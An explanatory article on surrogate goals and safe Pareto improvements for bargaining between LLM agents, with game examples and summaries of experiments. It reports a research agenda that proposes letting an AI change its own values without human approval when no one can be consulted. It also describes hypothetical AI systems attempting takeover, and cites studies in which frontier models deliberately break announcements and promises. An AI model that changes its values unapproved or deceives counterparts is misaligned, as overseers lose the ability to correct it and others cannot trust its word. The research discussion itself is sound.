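*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rival, Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the market. If Bob's agent is as opposed to her burning $100 as to the adverts, she can threaten to burn the money instead. Her chance of getting what she wants is the same, but if the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

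In the running example, suppose the threatener can threaten either to spend 30 to do 100 in harm or to burn 29 of its own money, and the agent treats the two threats alike. The threatener prefers the second threat because it loses slightly less if the agent refuses. The table shows the average results if the threatener always carries out refused threats.

| How often the agent concedes | Threatener's gain, original threat | Threatener's gain, surrogate threat | Owner's loss, original threat | Owner's loss, surrogate threat |
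|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 80% of the time | 2 | 2.2 | 28 | 8 |
| Never | −30 | −29 | 100 | 0 |

A surrogate goal helps most when the agent refuses every threat. If an unresponsive threatener can be persuaded to burn money instead, refusing doesn't harm the owner, so the agent doesn't need to make an exception for that threatener. If the agent always gives in, the surrogate goal makes no difference because nobody carries out a threat. It also fails with a threatener that doesn't detect the goal, such as a drunk person or a simple program with a fixed threat.

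The agent has to concede to surrogate threats as often as to original ones, even though surrogate threats are harmless. If it conceded to original threats 80% of the time and to surrogate threats only 50% of the time, the threatener would gain 2 on average from an original threat and lose 9.5 from a surrogate one. The threatener would then go back to threatening real harm, and the owner would lose 28 again.

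The threatener must also believe that the agent will respond to threats against the surrogate goal. Suppose it thinks there is a 5% chance that the goal is a sham and the agent would ignore any such threat. It then expects to get paid only 76% of the time, which makes threatening to burn 29 too risky. The agent can make up for this by responding to a threat to burn 23 as it would to an original threat that costs 30 to carry out. The threatener then gains about 2.1 on average from the surrogate threat, slightly more than from the original.

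### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. A safe Pareto improvement changes how the parties bargain so that all of them are at least as well off, whatever they would have done otherwise. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) explains why this is useful by comparing a game of Chicken with giving both players $5. Whether the $5 is better depends on how they would play Chicken, and each player may expect to win. A safe Pareto improvement lets them benefit without first settling how they would play.

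*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) does this by replacing a game with another that has the same strategic structure and better outcomes. In one example, two players agree to write moves on paper, and a binding agreement then determines what they actually do and pay. The first player's payoff comes first.

| Moves | Original game | New game |
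|---|---|---|
| **Both go straight** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| **Only the first goes straight** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| **Only the second goes straight** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| **Both swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The extra value comes from an option called Concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player has this option in the original game but would never choose it, because swerving is always better for it. Under the agreement, if only the first player writes "straight", the second concedes and the first transfers 3 to it, leaving them with 5 and 3. If both write "straight", a random draw makes them crash with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise, for an average of −2 each.

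The new game keeps some crashes because if going straight carried no risk, both players would do it more often. Each payoff in the new game is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players face the same strategic choice as before. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each goes straight one time in six in either game. Their average payoff is 2.67 in the original game and 3.83 in the new one.

The argument assumes that players play two games with the same structure in the same way, which *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states as a formal assumption. This assumption seems reasonable for players who care only about their payoffs, but less so for players who also care how those payoffs come about.

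Sauerberg and Oesterheld also show how outsiders can help when there is no spare option like Concede, as in the original game. There, the players' payoffs add up to 6 unless they crash, when they add up to −18. The players can agree never to crash and to pay an outsider 24 whenever both write "straight". Each still ends up with −9 in that case, so neither has a reason to play more aggressively. They sell the right to this payment beforehand and share the price. If each writes "straight" one time in six, the right is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. The arrangement requires an outsider who can't influence the game and an agreement that everyone can enforce.

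They tested several methods on random games with three to nine actions per player, using 50,000 games of each size. Letting players pay each other made safe Pareto improvements much more common and more valuable, especially in games like the one above. Random games are useful for comparing methods, but they may not resemble real conflicts.

### Keeping the same demands

In an April 2026 agenda on safe Pareto improvements, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that wants to prevent conflicts between powerful AI systems, argues that these improvements don't require the parties to agree on what is fair or to change their demands. The target can refuse as often as before and the threatener can demand as much, but they lose less when they fail to agree. One option is to simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting a real one.

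In another example from the agenda, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it gets less. They can keep these demands but agree that, if the talks fail, each will try to take over without using the device. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) calls this kind of approach renegotiation. The players' programs act as they would have by default, and switch to a better outcome only if the default would have been wasteful.

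However, a softer outcome can encourage more aggressive bargaining. Suppose the two sides in the running example agreed that after a refused threat the target would lose only 10 and the threatener nothing. The target would lose 90 less each time, but the threatener could now threaten everybody without risk, even when it was less than 75% sure of getting paid. The surrogate goal in the table avoids this problem because the threatener still has to burn 29 after a refusal.

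The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore suggests that an agent accept a safe Pareto improvement only if the other party's demands don't depend on whether the agent accepts it. A stricter condition is that the other party must demand what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the agent would refuse. For example, a party that demands 60% whether or not the agent accepts, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known the agent would refuse, meets the first condition but not the stricter one. Researchers disagree about whether the stricter condition is necessary.

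The parties may also disagree about which improvement to adopt, and then they have to bargain over that too. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments tends to make this disagreement harder to resolve, because payments let the parties shift gains between themselves.

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements without being told to, but worries that people or early systems will accidentally rule them out. For example, a developer might forbid an AI system to change its own values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution, but if a war between AI systems had killed everyone, no one would be left to approve the system's adoption of a surrogate goal. In its agenda, the group suggests allowing that change when no one can be consulted. It also plans to test whether models make commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements.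 So far, it has found models mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, even when given a lot of context.

### Experiments with language models

Few experiments have examined how language models respond to threats, and none seems to have tested whether an exception for one kind of threatener attracts more threats. The most relevant is Oesterheld and colleagues' study of surrogate goals. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4, each with an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant owner's business unless he buys a listing in its directory.

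In preliminary tests, some models seemed never to give in. Others gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers had to change the instructions to get more varied responses to real threats and fewer concessions to pointless ones, so the results are weak evidence of how models would respond to threats without these instructions.

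The researchers then compared four ways of giving a model a surrogate goal. The first explains the goal in the prompt. The second trains the model to respond to surrogate threats as it did to ordinary ones. The third divides the task into three steps: the model checks whether the message contains a surrogate threat, rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and responds to the rewritten version in a fresh context. That context doesn't include the original message, so the response can't be influenced by the fact that the original threat was harmless. The fourth uses the same three steps and adds training for the rewriting step.

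Training the model to respond directly worked best at making it treat the two kinds of threat alike. The three-step method worked nearly as well, and prompting was much worse. The researchers also tested whether the surrogate goal affected other decisions, using 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. In these scenarios, the three-step method changed the models' behaviour by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. Training changed it by about 9 points, and prompting without step-by-step reasoning changed it by more than 10.

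These results come from older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the three-step method often failed with GPT-3.5 because the model refused to rewrite the threats. The study shows that developers can give a language model something like a surrogate goal. The benefit to the owner depends on threateners noticing the goal and changing their threats, which the study doesn't test.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, a 2026 study of threats between models in simulated nuclear crises, opponents backed down after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions and often escalated instead. Deterrence worked mainly for models that had already shown they would follow through. GPT-5.2 had a reputation for restraint, and its opponents escalated because they predicted it would not respond aggressively. This resembles the reputation models, in which a player's past actions matter more than its statements. But a model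 playing a national leader in a nuclear crisis may behave differently from one threatened while managing a company's accounts.

Other experiments suggest that an AI agent shouldn't assume another agent will do what it announces. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models play six games over ten rounds. Each agent made a private plan, announced what it would do, and then acted. In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90% of the broken announcements were ones the agent had already planned to break. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another. Some models treated announcements as binding and others as cheap talk, which produced payoff differences that lasted through all ten rounds.

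*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) also reports that frontier models readily break public promises when they can gain by it. The researchers assigned the promises, and the models may have been more likely to break these than promises they wrote themselves. Neither study is about threats, but an agent that assumed every announced threat was binding could give in to a model that would not have carried it out.

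*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) finds that telling models how similar they are can lead them to cooperate. It measures similarity partly by how often two models give the same answers to decision theory questions, such as whether to cooperate with an exact copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two models answering at random would agree about 34% of the time. A high score might make an FDT agent more confident that another model decides as it does, but two models can agree on a multiple-choice test and still respond differently to threats.
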